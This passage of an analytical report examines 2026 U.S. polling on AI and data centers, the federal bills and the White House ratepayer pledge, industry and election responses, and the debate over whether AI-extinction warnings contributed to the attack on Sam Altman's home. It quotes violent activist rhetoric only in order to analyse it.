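A rise of 33 to 39 points in about a year is very large. Showing that it was unprecedented would require a comparison with repeated questions on other technologies, which the published claims don't include. Alberto states that opinion turned faster than it did against nuclear power or wind farms but gives no earlier series for either. Gallup has asked about local nuclear plants since 2001, and opposition never went above 63%. Data centers are therefore less popular than nuclear plants ever were in Gallup's polls, but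 that doesn't show which lost support faster. Opinion has moved faster on other subjects, such as George W. Bush, whose approval rose by more than 30 points within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

### Is AI developing too fast?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but it isn't clear whether that share has grown. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. In it, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. AP-NORC gave no earlier figure for comparison.

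Other pollsters asked similar questions in 2026 and got a wide range of answers:

- 63% of adults in February said AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% weren't sure, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- 71% said it was moving too fast in a poll from May 9 to 11, according to YouGov (2026).
- 44% said AI was developing too quickly in a Politico/Public First poll of 2,035 adults that Alberto dates to May.

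The pollsters asked different questions in February, May and September, so their figures of 63%, 71% and 64% are weak evidence that alarm about AI rose in the spring and faded by the fall. Two polls in May alone differed by 27 points.

In Ferenstein's poll, about 30% of Democrats, roughly half of Republicans and 77% of technology founders wanted America to accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible, according to the Journal report in To Vima. Yet 68% of Republicans in the Economist/YouGov poll that Axios cited in May said AI was advancing too quickly. Unless the two samples were very different, some Republicans would have agreed with both statements. They may want their country to win a technological race that they wish were slower, or "innovation" may sound better to them than "AI." The Journal did not give the dates, sample or exact wording of Ferenstein's poll, so there is no way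 to check.

The gap between founders and everyone else is easier to believe. A 2025 survey that Alberto lists found that 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

### Party and place

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI almost equally, but Democrats are more likely to oppose new data centers nearby. In 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to figures in Alberto. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in the summer of 2026 that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area.

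In Wisconsin, Democrats and independents soured on large data centers much faster than Republicans did. In October 2025, Marquette found that 56% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the centers' costs outweighed their benefits. Four months later, the share had risen to 85% among Democrats and 76% among independents, but only 55% among Republicans. The Trump administration's promotion of data centers may have made Democrats readier to oppose them and Republicans slower to. Even so, a majority of Republicans in both polls thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

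In a July Politico/Public First poll, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within 3 miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Both figures are much lower than Annenberg's, but the gap between the two sides is about as wide.

Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition to data centers between urban and rural residents, or by age, race, education or income. Rural counties may have more fights over data centers because developers want large, cheap sites, not because rural residents dislike data centers more. Opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%). Annenberg did find a difference by age, with 70% of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57% of those 65 and older.

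Virginians have lived with data centers the longest, and the share of the state's voters who were comfortable with one nearby fell by half between 2023 and 2026. In Loudoun County, where data centers provide almost half of property tax revenue, 51% of voters thought data centers were making tax bills worse, according to Alberto. Some may not know where the county's money comes from, and others may have seen their tax bills rise with their home values even though the tax rate fell.

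### Would people vote on it?

People who dislike AI may still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. Pollsters use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people when they choose a candidate. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI's salience had risen the fastest over the past year among the 39 political issues it studied, To Vima reported in May. But AI still ranked behind the economy, immigration and foreign policy, and its fast rise may partly reflect a low starting point.

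Strength of feeling predicts political effect better than opposition alone, because people who strongly oppose a project are more likely to attend a hearing or sign a petition. Gallup found that 48% of respondents strongly opposed a local data center and 7% strongly favored one. By August, more than 60% of voters in the Heatmap poll were strongly opposed and 4% were strongly in favor.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) noted that a majority of voters told exit pollsters in November that data centers were a top issue for them. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, argued instead that it was "an affordability election," with data centers as the part voters could see. These readings are compatible, because a voter who blames data centers for an electricity bill may call them a top issue without caring about AI. The same voter could also call the economy and health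 care top issues, so the exit poll result doesn't show that data centers mattered most.

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think than of how much they care. Lundry counted 47 measures, a few more than Ballotpedia did, and the side that wanted restrictions won 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast on them. Voters who had come to choose a governor could oppose a data center on the same ballot with no extra effort. They also didn't have to weigh data centers against other issues, such as taxes, as they might when choosing a candidate.

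Labow also reported that 39% of voters said neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Voters who trusted neither party could be very worried about AI and still base their vote on something else.

### More use, little more trust

Americans used AI more as their views of it got worse. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who said they never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%.

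Trust in AI didn't rise as its use grew. In both Quinnipiac polls, only about a fifth of adults thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. People can use AI without trusting it. A student can ask a chatbot for ideas and check the answers, and some workers may use AI because their employer expects it.

People who used AI more had a better opinion of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and other traits. Using AI may not be what makes people like it, though, because people who already like it have more reason to use it. Excitement also fell among regular users. According to Alberto, Gallup found that it had dropped 18 points in a year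 even among 14- to 29-year-olds who used AI daily.

The difference between heavy users and nonusers nearly disappeared for data centers. Annenberg found that 60% of heavy users opposed new ones in their area, compared with 64% of nonusers. A chatbot works equally well wherever the data center is, so using one gives people no personal reason to want a data center nearby.

### Polls on violence

No pollster appears to have published a survey on whether violence against AI companies or their executives is justified. There are more general surveys, such as PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), which has a chapter on whether violence is justified to advance political goals. But people may answer differently about violence against a technology company.

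After the Altman attack, some people posted messages supporting the attacker. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, described their number as limited but notable, and much smaller than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. Such messages can't replace a poll, because people choose whether to post, one person can post many times, and a joke can look like an endorsement.

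Even a proper poll could easily exaggerate support for violence, because so few people support it. Suppose 2% of Americans think attacking an AI executive is justified, and a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question about it. If 60 of them click at random, about 30 will say yes. Of the other 940, about 19 will say yes and mean it. The pollster would then report about 5% support, more than double the true figure, and most of the "supporters" would have answered at random. The same 60 people would hardly affect the result of a question on which the public is evenly split.

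Attentive people can also misunderstand the question. "Violence" could mean breaking a window or killing someone, and "ever justified" could make people think of a dictatorship or self-defense. Others may say yes to express anger at rich executives, without wanting anyone hurt. A better survey would describe a specific act, let people say they are unsure and ask what they had in mind. rkennedy01 (2025) came closer to this in *Support for Violence in the U.S*, by putting two of YouGov's questions on political violence to 502 people through an AI interviewer, which allows follow-up questions. Even a reliable answer would measure only approval, and very few people who approve of an attack would carry one out.

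## How did politicians and AI companies respond to the anger?

Members of Congress proposed limits on data centers and chatbots, the White House got AI companies to promise to pay for their own electricity, and the industry spent heavily on elections. Many of these responses began before the April attacks. Two senators introduced a bill on data centers' power supply in February, seven companies accepted the White House's pledge on March 4, and two progressives proposed a national freeze on data center construction on March 25. Anger over power prices had already helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, according to Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

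### Who felt "under siege"?

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told The Wall Street Journal in May, "People just feel like they're under siege." The remark could easily seem to be about the victims of the firebombing and the shooting, because the article describes both attacks near the top. The article, which the blogger JL (2026) reposted in *How Americans' Anti-AI Rebellion Is Becoming "Acute Crisis" Threatening Growth*, adds that Ron Gibson found a second, abusive note two days after the shots at his door.

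But Hawley's remark comes later, right after a passage about the voters in Festus, the towns trying to ban data centers and the people joining Facebook groups against them. The "people" in his remark are ordinary Americans who feel that technology companies are forcing something on them, not Altman, Gibson or AI executives worried about their safety.

The Journal printed only one sentence from Hawley, so this reading relies on context, but his June 9 op-ed, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), supports it. He urged the country to "listen to the people in Festus" and described families watching construction trucks arrive and asking, "Will my well run dry?" He also mentioned graduates booing commencement speakers as a sign of how worried people were about work.

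Hawley had held these views well before the spring. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), published in January, reported that he had opposed fellow Republican senator Ted Cruz's attempts to stop states from regulating AI. His bills would also have barred companies from training AI on copyrighted works and made them disclose AI-related layoffs. He said that talking to parents whose children had been harmed after using chatbots had hardened his position. Axios also called him a potential 2028 presidential candidate, and he openly told Republicans that skepticism about AI would win them votes.

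### Hawley's bill on data centers

The GRID Act, formally the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would take large data centers off the public electricity grid. Hawley introduced it on February 11 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It covers private data centers that need at least 20 megawatts of power, roughly what 15,000 to 20,000 homes use on average.

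New data centers would need their own power supply, including backup power, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Existing ones could stay on the grid for up to ten years if the secretary of energy certified each year that they were not raising other customers' rates. An owner whose data center did raise rates could still qualify by paying to offset the increase. Breaking the rule would cost at least $1 million a day.

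The bill would also end much of the secrecy that angered people in Festus and elsewhere. Companies would have to disclose any land they acquired for a data center and any related deals with local governments and utilities.

Separate power plants would protect households from paying for new lines and substations, but they could make life worse for a data center's neighbors. The NAACP has sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it ran gas turbines without a valid air permit in Southaven, Mississippi. The GRID Act would require these power plants to obey pollution laws, but a gas plant that complies still produces fumes and noise. Other customers would also lose the chance to share the cost of the existing grid with a very large user.

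The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. In March, E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* called it one of the more aggressive proposals. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026), a July review of federal action, mentions the bill's introduction but no vote on it.

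### Hawley's bill on chatbots

The GUARD Act would ban companies from offering minors "AI companions," chatbots that simulate friendship or another personal relationship. All chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves. K-12 Dive reported that fines could reach $100,000 per offense and that every user would have to verify their age.

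Age checks are the weakest part of the bill. A company can't identify the minors among its users without checking the adults too, and one critic told Roll Call that the resulting stores of personal data would be "honeypots" for criminals. Some opponents also argue that the checks restrict adults' free speech. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has used this argument to block some state age-verification laws, at least temporarily. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups found the bill's language too broad.

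The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on April 30, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House the same day. By June, Hawley was complaining of "pressure against giving the bill a vote" in the full Senate, which is not known to have voted on it by early December.

Other bills on children's safety got further. The House passed a package in June, and the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a stronger one in August. The Senate package would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage their children's use of chatbots. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reported that the two chambers disagreed about whether companies should have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

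In November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included a different Hawley bill. He and the Democrat Richard Durbin wanted to let more victims of online child sexual abuse sue platforms that had knowingly or recklessly facilitated it, according to Mollenkamp (2026), *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

### The proposed national freeze

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York wanted a temporary halt to all new AI data centers. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, the freeze would last until national safeguards ensured that AI is safe, that workers share in its economic gains, and that data centers don't raise utility prices or harm communities or the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries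 without similar safeguards.

Unlike most local moratoriums, this one was meant to slow AI itself. The March announcement warned of a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet" and listed "the future of humanity" among the things at stake. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, her office's announcement replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability." She still spoke of "existential harm," so her position may not have changed, but talk of jobs and household bills probably appealed to more people than talk of extinction.

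*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Ocasio-Cortez's office, listed nine cosponsors, all Democrats. One was André Carson, whose district covers most of Indianapolis.

Daly reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties had already rejected the idea. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a freeze would be a "surrender flag" to China. The export ban partly addresses this concern because it would make it harder for companies to move their projects abroad, but China could still build data centers with its own equipment. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may accept a smaller American lead in exchange for time, but someone who mainly fears Chinese power won't.

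In his announcement, Sanders pointed out that some AI leaders had talked about slowing down. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said they would support a slowdown if other countries also slowed down, while the bill would freeze American construction whatever China did.

Another problem is that the "temporary" freeze could last for many years. It would end only when Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, and Congress has struggled to pass even narrow AI bills. Supporters could reply that the freeze would finally give AI companies a strong reason to want a law.

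### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump's answer to complaints about electricity bills was a voluntary promise. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI accepted it on March 4. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies guarantee that data centers' energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs." They promise to:

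- build, bring or buy the power they need;
- pay for all the new power lines and other equipment that serve their data centers;
- negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not."

The last promise protects other customers if the AI boom ends. A utility might build a $500 million line and substation for a data center, expecting the owner to pay for them over 20 years. If the data center closes after five, the utility still has to recover most of the money, and it may charge its other customers. This is a real risk. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate that up to half of the large data centers announced for 2026 might never be built.

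On July 23, the White House added more than 200 utilities, developers, cooperatives and states to the pledge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House announced expansion of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Adding utilities made the pledge more useful, because a technology company can't set up a separate rate without the utility. The White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026) collects praise from the companies and from five governors, all Republicans.

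Still, the proclamation sets no deadline, penalty or way of checking whether a company has kept its word. The House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved a Ratepayer Protection Act in July, but the bill would only require state regulators to consider a standard, not adopt one. Travis Fisher, an energy expert quoted in the Cato Institute's *Data-Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says* (2026), called this a "thoughts and prayers" approach and favored more competition among power suppliers instead.

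Klaus and MacCarthy are more hopeful. They think the pledge made it politically easier for states, which regulate household electricity rates, to write binding rules. (Their publisher, Brookings, receives donations from four of the original signers but says donors don't influence its authors.) But R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump’s AI ratepayer protection* argues that prices would keep rising even without new data centers. If so, a household whose bill goes up can't easily tell whether the companies broke their promise.

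Even a pledge that worked perfectly would leave most of the opposition in place. In the Gallup poll that found about seven in ten Americans opposed a local data center, only 15% of opponents cited higher utility bills or energy costs, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Half cited resource use, 22% cited quality of life and 14% disliked AI. Some people who gave other reasons surely mind higher bills too, but even free electricity wouldn't reduce a data center's noise or size.

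### The companies' answers

In May, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the bad mood on lingering anger at social media companies, negative press coverage and "doomers" spreading worst-case scenarios. "Doomer" is an often hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Lehane told the Journal that people who constantly talk about AI "from a fear perspective" will make the public afraid of it.

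He may be partly right about the press. Most Americans who oppose data centers don't knowingly live near one, so they must have learned about them from the news or other people. But "doomers" explain little of the opposition in places like Festus, where people complained about being ignored. A New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald found that many of AI's critics were unfamiliar with the label. Some of the best-known warnings came from people running AI companies, such as Musk, who said in December 2025 that he had "a lot of AI nightmares."

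Others in the industry accused critics of manipulating the public. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organizations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. The worry is fair because a survey can show that a message works without showing that it is true. But political campaigns of all kinds test messages, and AI companies were also looking for better ones.

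At a data center conference in Washington, one executive called opponents "cave people." Ernest Popescu, whose company is developing the Indianapolis project that Gibson supported, was more self-critical. He said there was a "disconnect" between what the industry was saying and what was happening.

By August, Lehane sounded more like Popescu. He told Axios that companies had to "show up, listen, and directly respond" to local concerns about electricity and water, according to *The new existential threat to AI*. Meta had just announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it owns or plans data centers. That is a lot of money for those communities, but a Louisiana official expected a single Meta project to bring in about as much in taxes over five years. Tax revenue is also more dependable for a town than a fund that the company controls.

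Altman responded to the April attack on his home with a blog post. In an August interview with Time, he said, "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," and that people were "pretty negative on AI" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*). The words "right now" suggest that he expected the mood to improve.

### Election money

The industry's largest political effort was Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. By late June it had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). TechYes (2026) put the total at $140 million and named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen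 and Ben Horowitz as its main funders. At one point in the spring, Andreessen and Horowitz's firm was the largest donor in the midterms, according to Semafor's *AI assumes larger role in US elections*.

AI companies supported different sides. Public First Action, which backs candidates who want safeguards on AI, had $50 million on hand, including $20 million from Anthropic.

The best-known contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City, which Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety rules, lost on June 23. His defeat is weak evidence that the industry's money worked, because donors on both sides funded the race and voters had other reasons to choose between two Democrats. Axios noted that the spending also made AI a more visible issue, which is risky for an industry that most voters distrust.

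### Data centers in the midterms

Candidates mostly talked about data centers rather than AI's other dangers. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an ad calling Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers" because Husted had supported tax breaks for them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) described a Texas ad that began with someone asking a chatbot about electricity.

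Republicans were in a harder position. Trump championed data centers and said communities that rejected them would end up "backwards and poor," according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. But 60% of Republican voters opposed data centers in a Fox News poll that Osmonbekov cited. Some Republican politicians therefore broke with him. Representative Nancy Mace proposed a one-year moratorium in South Carolina, and Tom Tiffany, the party's candidate for governor of Wisconsin, attacked his Democratic opponent for having wanted the state to become an AI data hub.

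Republican strategists also argued over who should deal with the damage. One told Axios (*Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026) that party groups had spent months raising money from technology companies while withholding resources from candidates under attack.

Democrats won the midterms in what Political Wire called a landslide, but that doesn't show that voters were punishing Republicans over data centers. In Pennsylvania, for instance, the Republican candidate for governor campaigned on halting data center development, while the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had just tightened the rules for developers. Voters there could choose either party and still vote for a critic of data centers. The local ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters wanted, because they took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 contests.

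### What had changed by December

None of the federal bills described above is known to have become law by early December. States did more, though some of their rules came before the spring.

| State | Action | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Regulators' decision, November 2025 | Very large users must pay at least 85% of contracted costs for power lines and 60% for generation, even if they don't use the power | Klaus and MacCarthy |
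| Ohio | Regulators' rule, in force by July 2026 | Large new users must repay the utility for everything it builds for them | Klaus and MacCarthy |
| New York | Governor's moratorium, July 2026 | Pauses new data centers of the largest kind | Axios |
| Texas | Governor's order, August 2026 | Regulators must scrutinize data centers before they connect to the grid | Osmonbekov |
| Pennsylvania | Governor's order, August 2026 | Sets energy, environmental and community requirements and ends fast-track permits for AI data centers | Osmonbekov |

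The Virginia and Ohio rules turn parts of the pledge into legal obligations. Virginia's rule also requires contracts of at least 14 years, so a company can't close after two years and leave other customers with the bill. Georgia's legislature considered a measure to keep other customers from paying data centers' electricity costs, but did not pass it. States were also acting on children's use of AI while Congress debated the issue, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

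It is harder to tell whether the companies behaved differently. Some signers of the pledge were already doing what it asks. The utility PPL, for example, said it already had enforceable rates for large users. Meta announced its fund as a plan for future spending.

OpenAI kept seeking more computing capacity despite the anger. In the month that Altman said people hated data centers, the company agreed to secure about 8 gigawatts of capacity in southern Ohio. Its original target for Stargate, its whole American data center program, had been 10 gigawatts. Sachin Katti, who oversees OpenAI's computing, told Time, "If anything, we should have bought a lot more."

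## Did warnings about AI catastrophe contribute to the violence?

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction probably influenced the Altman attack, since the writings that prosecutors attribute to Daniel Moreno-Gama are about that fear. It is much harder to tell whether he would have turned to violence without those warnings. Even if they contributed, it doesn't follow that people who believe them should keep quiet.

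### The accusation

Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomers" should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI but didn't blame a particular side. The RealClearMarkets op-ed *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) called for "dialing down the doomer rhetoric."

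Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a more careful version of the argument in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). She claimed that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose, can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric" even when nobody calls for violence, and she did not accuse the best-known activists of calling for it.

The strongest version of the accusation is that the warnings can make violence seem like self-defense. Most people think it is right to use force against someone who is about to kill them, if nothing else will stop the attacker. If a person believes that a few companies will soon kill everyone, and also decides that protests and laws will come too late, violence can seem like self-defense on behalf of the whole world. Even if the people giving the warning don't want this, one person who reasons this way among ten million who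 hear it is enough for an attack.

Some activists did describe AI developers as killers. Months before the Altman attack, Weiss-Blatt collected examples in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI, said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved. In September 2024 the other cofounder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head." His statement described shooting AI developers as reasonable, which goes well beyond warning about the technology.

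Krishnan's word "incite" is still too strong for most of what critics of AI have said. In American law, speech is incitement only if the speaker intends to cause lawless action right away and is likely to succeed. A book or podcast that predicts extinction falls well short of that standard. It is more plausible that such warnings influenced the attackers than that the critics who gave them are guilty of inciting the attacks.

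### The accused man's contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Kirchner and Reichstadter took part in it before they started Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to hold nonviolent protests that broke the law, and PauseAI forbids illegal protests. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US. Stop AI's members later blockaded OpenAI's offices, and several stood trial for it.

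Moreno-Gama posted in online forums run by both groups, but there is no evidence that he belonged to either. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined the group's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. It also said that he had attended no events, joined no campaigns and held no role, and that it banned him after the attack.

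The suspect in the Altman attack used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist," according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. The name comes from a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On December 3, 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI did not identify the message its moderators had flagged. If it was this one, they were right to be uneasy, but an activist could write the same sentence to encourage people to join a march.

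Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* accuses PauseAI of giving the suspect six "community roles" and of deleting his messages after the attack. The roles probably matter less than the accusation suggests, because a Discord role is a label on an account that may mark an interest or open extra channels, and users can often pick their own. Someone could have six roles without holding any position in the organization. PauseAI said a moderator began deleting the messages, as happens with any ban, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them.

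Garry's List also alleges that moderators once deleted a member's complaint about violent rhetoric instead of acting on it. That would be a more serious failure, and PauseAI's statement did not address the allegation.

His contact with Stop AI was briefer. The group said he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" It said he stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes.

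The question looks alarming in hindsight. At the time, a moderator could reasonably have taken it for a newcomer checking the rules, and police could have done little with it. But the exchange shows the limits of banning violent talk, since the ban kept such talk off the forum without changing what he thought.

Both groups had an obvious reason to play down their contact with him. But they gave specific details that investigators could check against the forums' records, so lying would have been very risky.

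The number of messages is a poor measure of how much the forums influenced Moreno-Gama, since someone can read a forum every day and hardly ever post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that PauseAI's rhetoric may have affected Moreno-Gama, or he may have gone to PauseAI because he was already afraid. KRDO reported that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with murdering the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. If that killing gave Moreno-Gama the idea of attacking an executive, the idea came from a case unrelated to AI.

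### Sam Kirchner and the "nonviolence ship"

Kirchner's story is in some ways better evidence for the accusation, because he was a committed activist and not a visitor to a forum. He had often spoken publicly in favor of nonviolence. Friends told The Atlantic that he was struggling under his belief that AI would soon kill everyone, and that he often talked about it killing his sister. His break with the group came in November 2025, about five months before the Altman attack:

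- On Sunday, November 16, he argued with other organizers about the wording of their message. That evening he allegedly demanded access to the group's money from its leader, Matthew Hall, and punched him several times in the head when he refused.
- On Monday he apologized but seemed torn, according to Hall, and said that nonviolence wasn't working. Members called the police, but nothing came of it.
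- On Friday, November 21, he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI and missed a court hearing over an earlier blockade. Members found his apartment unlocked and his laptop and phone still there. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

Kirchner's well-known remark dates from that Monday. Hall told The Atlantic, in an article published about two weeks after the disappearance, "I believe his exact words were: 'The nonviolence ship has sailed for me.'" The article appears to be the first published source for the remark. Hall was recalling a private conversation with a man who had allegedly just assaulted him, and the magazine couldn't reach Kirchner for comment.

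By July 2026 the remark had changed. Murdock, citing a new Wall Street Journal article, quoted it as "The ship may have sailed on nonviolence." This wording is more tentative than Hall's version, which was about Kirchner alone, but it sounds like a judgment about the whole movement. Murdock introduced the quote with "Some AI haters want blood," gave no date for it and turned immediately to the April attacks. He also called Kirchner a "Stop AI activist," though the group had expelled him eight months earlier. A reader could easily think that an active member had made the remark in response to the attacks.

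In a statement on November 22, which Techdirt reproduced, Stop AI said it had kept its cofounder from getting the money, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, expelled him and alerted the major AI companies. It disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms."

Accounts of the danger Kirchner posed differ. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people." City Journal wrote that Hall had refused to let Kirchner buy a weapon with the group's funds, while Stop AI said only that Hall feared Kirchner might get one. Goldman reported that Kirchner was still missing in mid-April. No public evidence connects him to either of that month's attacks.

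Kirchner's case supports both sides. He thought AI would kill everyone, and he apparently gave up on nonviolence, much as Weiss-Blatt had feared. But the people who noticed and called the police shared his fear of extinction. PauseAI argued after the Altman attack that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone," with nobody urging restraint. Kirchner's case gives that argument some support, though PauseAI has an interest in making it, and Moreno-Gama had found two such groups and neither restrained him.

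### Should people stop giving the warnings?

The most basic reply to the accusation is that a warning can be true even if someone reacts to it violently. A doctor who finds that a factory is poisoning a town's water should say so, even though an angry resident might attack the owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known person predicting extinction from AI, mocked the idea that a belief must be false if someone might use it to justify violence. He wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the laws of physics would then have to check for that possibility and avoid it.

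He is right about the logic, but his reply answers a claim that careful critics don't make. Weiss-Blatt can think the warnings are both false and dangerous, for separate reasons. The reply also doesn't address how people should phrase a warning they believe. In the example, the doctor could describe the poison without calling for the owner's death.

Mowshowitz, who also thinks AI will probably kill everyone, took this point seriously. He argued that people should stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil" and saying that the companies "brought this on themselves," even if they think these statements are accurate. He still defended saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. This is a good distinction, because people may need to know about the prediction, but calling someone a "mass murderer" adds nothing about the size of the risk and encourages listeners to think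 about punishment.

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argued in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that companies should be open about risks but that the discussion must rest on "facts and not fear." This standard is hard to apply because people disagree about whether extinction is a realistic possibility, and an estimate of the risk can be frightening even when stated calmly. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

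Critics of the industry also pointed out that its own leaders had given the same warnings. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quoted Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world." He later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us" and signed a letter about the risk of extinction. After the attack, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed irresponsible talk about AI, which Gizmodo found hard to accept from a company whose chief executive had talked this way for years.

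This shows that activists aren't the only ones giving the warnings, not that the warnings are harmless. Who gives them may matter quite a lot in this case, because posts apparently written by Moreno-Gama cited Elon Musk's warnings. A prediction of disaster is more convincing from someone who is building the technology, since he seems to have every reason to deny it. Hours after the attack, Altman himself wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics," Lozano and Oyekanmi reported.

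### Would violence reduce the risk?

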